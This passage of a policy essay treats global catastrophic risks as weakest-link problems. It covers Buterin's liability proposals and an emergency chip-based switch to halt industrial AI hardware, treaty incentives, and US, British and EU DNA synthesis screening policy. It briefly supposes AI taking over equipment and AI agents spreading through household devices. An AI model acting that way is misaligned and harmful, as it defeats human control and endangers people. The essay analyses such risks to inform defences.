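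Decentralised defence also needs funding. Buterin acknowledges that technologies without central control often lack a business model, and proposes new ways to fund them. In one, jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. This could help pay for inventing a better filter, which is a best-shot task, but the proposal does not address the cost of installing and maintaining filters in every school in a poor country.

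Critics told Buterin that advanced AI might arrive within a few years, long before the defences were ready. Buterin's preferred response is legal liability, including for the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do serious harm. Liability would give data centres a strong reason to improve their security, but it would work less well for the owner of a $55 TV box, who could not pay the damages from a catastrophe.

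If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Consumer devices would be exempt, partly to avoid "forcing draconian measures on small countries against their will". Buterin opposes central control but would accept this central switch in an emergency. He regards it as a stopgap because software that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later, and AI agents may already be able to spread through household devices.

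### Incentives between governments

In the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett sees no reason to presume that the world would be better off without sovereign states. Peoples and governments want very different things, and a world government would inevitably favour some over others. But Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, because states are free to stay out and the good requires every state to take part. The alternative is to change what a country gains by taking part.

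Pollution from oil tankers shows how this can work. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return journey and then flush the oily water into the sea. From the 1920s governments negotiated limits on these discharges, but nobody could effectively enforce them far from shore. In the 1970s governments agreed to require separate tanks for seawater, which an inspector can check in port. Ports could turn away ships without separate tanks, and as more ports did so, the older ships became less useful to their owners. By late 2003, countries with almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage had joined the agreement, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect.

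Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, penalised countries outside the agreement by restricting trade with them in the banned chemicals. Rich members also paid poor ones for the extra cost of complying. A similar threat of trade restrictions did much less to protect Atlantic tuna. Only about 35 countries had joined the tuna agreement, so a country that ignored it could still sell its fish to many others.

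These cases support Barrett's view that governments can do a great deal without a government above them. But clean seas and the ozone layer are summation goods, for which 97% participation is excellent, whereas a single country outside an eradication campaign can defeat it. Eradication therefore needs incentives strong enough to persuade the most reluctant country, and that country must be able to respond to them.

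### When a state cannot respond

The preface to the task force's volume suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because Sudan's long civil war paused. WHO could not have stopped the fighting and had no authority to try. A trade penalty would not have helped either, because a government cannot vaccinate people in territory it doesn't control.

Barrett argues that war "waged for the right reasons" can supply a public good, and gives the example of the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, which the UN Security Council had authorised. But removing an invading army is very different from running a vaccination campaign in a collapsed state. Authorising an intervention is also a weakest-link problem. The council can act only if at least nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members votes against, so its power to intervene depends on the least willing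 of those five.

Some writers doubt that outsiders should try to repair failed states. In *Fixing failed states*, Logan and Preble reject the widely held view that such states threaten the whole world and that powerful countries should therefore fix them. *Reconstructing Weak and Failed States* uses Somalia to argue that supporters of intervention wrongly assume that foreign governments will produce something better, and overlook the possibility that those governments will fail.

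Both criticisms are about rebuilding whole states, and disease control usually requires much less. Health workers brought Somalia's 2013 polio outbreak under control while the country was still at war. They need access to particular places for a particular purpose, which they can sometimes negotiate with whoever controls the area. If an armed group refuses, an invasion might secure access, but it might also make every vaccinator look like an enemy. There is no good general solution for this case, and a world government would have the same problem.

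### Acting at a few suppliers

Another approach is to reduce the number of links. Bostrom suggests that governments could limit DNA synthesis to "a small number of closely monitored providers" instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA.

Laboratories already order most of their custom DNA from specialist companies, which make it from a genetic sequence the customer sends. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known sequences of concern and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Getting the DNA is only one step towards making a pathogen, so screening can't prevent every attack, but many attackers would have to get past it.

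One company that doesn't screen can undo much of this. If 20 companies each catch 95% of dangerous orders and a refusal has no consequences, a buyer who tries all 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will accept. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that ends the attempt, the chance falls to 5%.

If one of the 20 then stops screening, a buyer who knows which one will always succeed, whatever the other 19 do. A buyer who doesn't know and picks a company at random will succeed about 10% of the time if the first refusal still ends the attempt. So the strict minimum rule applies to a well-informed attacker. Reporting refusals makes the defence depend less on the weakest company when the attacker is less informed.

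With fewer companies, it is easier to monitor them all but harder to do without any one of them. The table assumes companies of equal size, each with a 1% annual chance of a serious screening failure.

| Number of companies | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Share of supply lost if one closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

The last column matters because scientists need synthetic DNA to develop tests and vaccines. A world with one supplier could lose its entire supply during a pandemic.

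Technology may also increase the number of links again. Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so thousands of laboratories could each become a supplier. Governments can respond by regulating the machines' manufacturers, who are still few. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that US guidelines from 2024 asked manufacturers to build in a check that the machine must complete before it makes a sequence. This works only if owners can't disable the check.

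### The rules for DNA orders

The United States has tried voluntary rules and conditions on funding, but has not made nucleic acid screening compulsory for everyone. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the first official guidance to 2010. Companies turned it into industry standards, which they updated in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023.

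Voluntary screening has gone further than a simple free-rider account would predict. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed in June, many of the largest providers already screen and record their orders. They have reputations to protect, and a scandal could damage the whole industry. But a small company can attract customers by charging less and asking fewer questions, and in a weakest-link problem that company matters more than the large ones.

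The White House science office, OSTP, added a financial incentive with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which said that researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened. This rewarded careful companies, but an attacker could avoid the requirement by buying without federal funding. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar point and asked Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work.

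An executive order of May 2025 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026 the government's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still listed the new version as forthcoming. Under the 2024 framework, companies were to check a wider range of sequences from October 2026. The June letter called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory before its session ended, and welcomed the bills already under discussion.

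The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but companies don't have to follow it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. The proposal becomes law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

A large market could still raise standards abroad. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that if the United States required screening for all American customers, Chinese companies would have to screen too or lose access to the largest market. The same approach improved oil tankers. It should work on any company whose American sales are worth more than the cost of screening.

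It would not work on a company with no American customers. Excluding that company would also not protect Americans the way banning an unsafe airline does, because an attacker could buy the DNA abroad and the resulting pathogen could still reach the United States. The case for similar laws in many countries is therefore strong. Countries can pass these laws without a world government, but somebody would have to find the companies the laws don't cover and persuade their governments to act.

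### When the centre fails

Every central system creates a new weakest link, the centre itself. Bostrom recognises that a world government could become a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also warns against relying too much on governance. Buterin argues that central institutions are often the source of the danger. His examples are government-funded virus research, which may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though this remains unproven, and the WHO's long delay in accepting that the virus spread through the air.

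Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether the benefits of central power outweigh this risk. If a world authority reduced the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the authority would be worth having only if its chance of becoming such a tyranny was below 0.9% a year. Nobody knows either number well enough to compare them with confidence. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since Bostrom points out that a surveillance system takes years to build and there might be only days of warning before a new weapon appears.

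Dividing control among several bodies makes abuse harder, but it can also make accidents more likely. In Buterin's scheme, all three bodies have to sign each week. If each had a 0.1% chance of missing a signature through a mistake or a cyberattack, the world's industrial AI hardware would have a 14% chance of being shut down by accident in any year. If any two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.02%, but two bodies would have to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous AI.

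DNA screening involves a similar choice. If every company relied on the same list of dangerous sequences, they would all miss any sequence the list left out. Two independently made screening tools that each missed 5% of dangerous orders would together miss 0.25%, if their errors were unrelated. They would also stop more harmless orders, which would delay scientists' work, and some companies might switch one of the tools off as a result.

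These systems also differ greatly in how much they compel people. Bostrom would limit preventive policing to acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the monitoring would cover everybody, including people in countries that had voted against it. He allows that, in theory, a dominant superpower could impose the system on the rest of the world. People who never agreed to it would have good reason to evade it, and a few successful evasions could defeat its purpose. A screening law, by contrast, applies mainly to companies and laboratories, and most people will never order DNA. Legislatures can pass it, courts can review it, and a country that finds it too strict can amend it without waiting for other countries.
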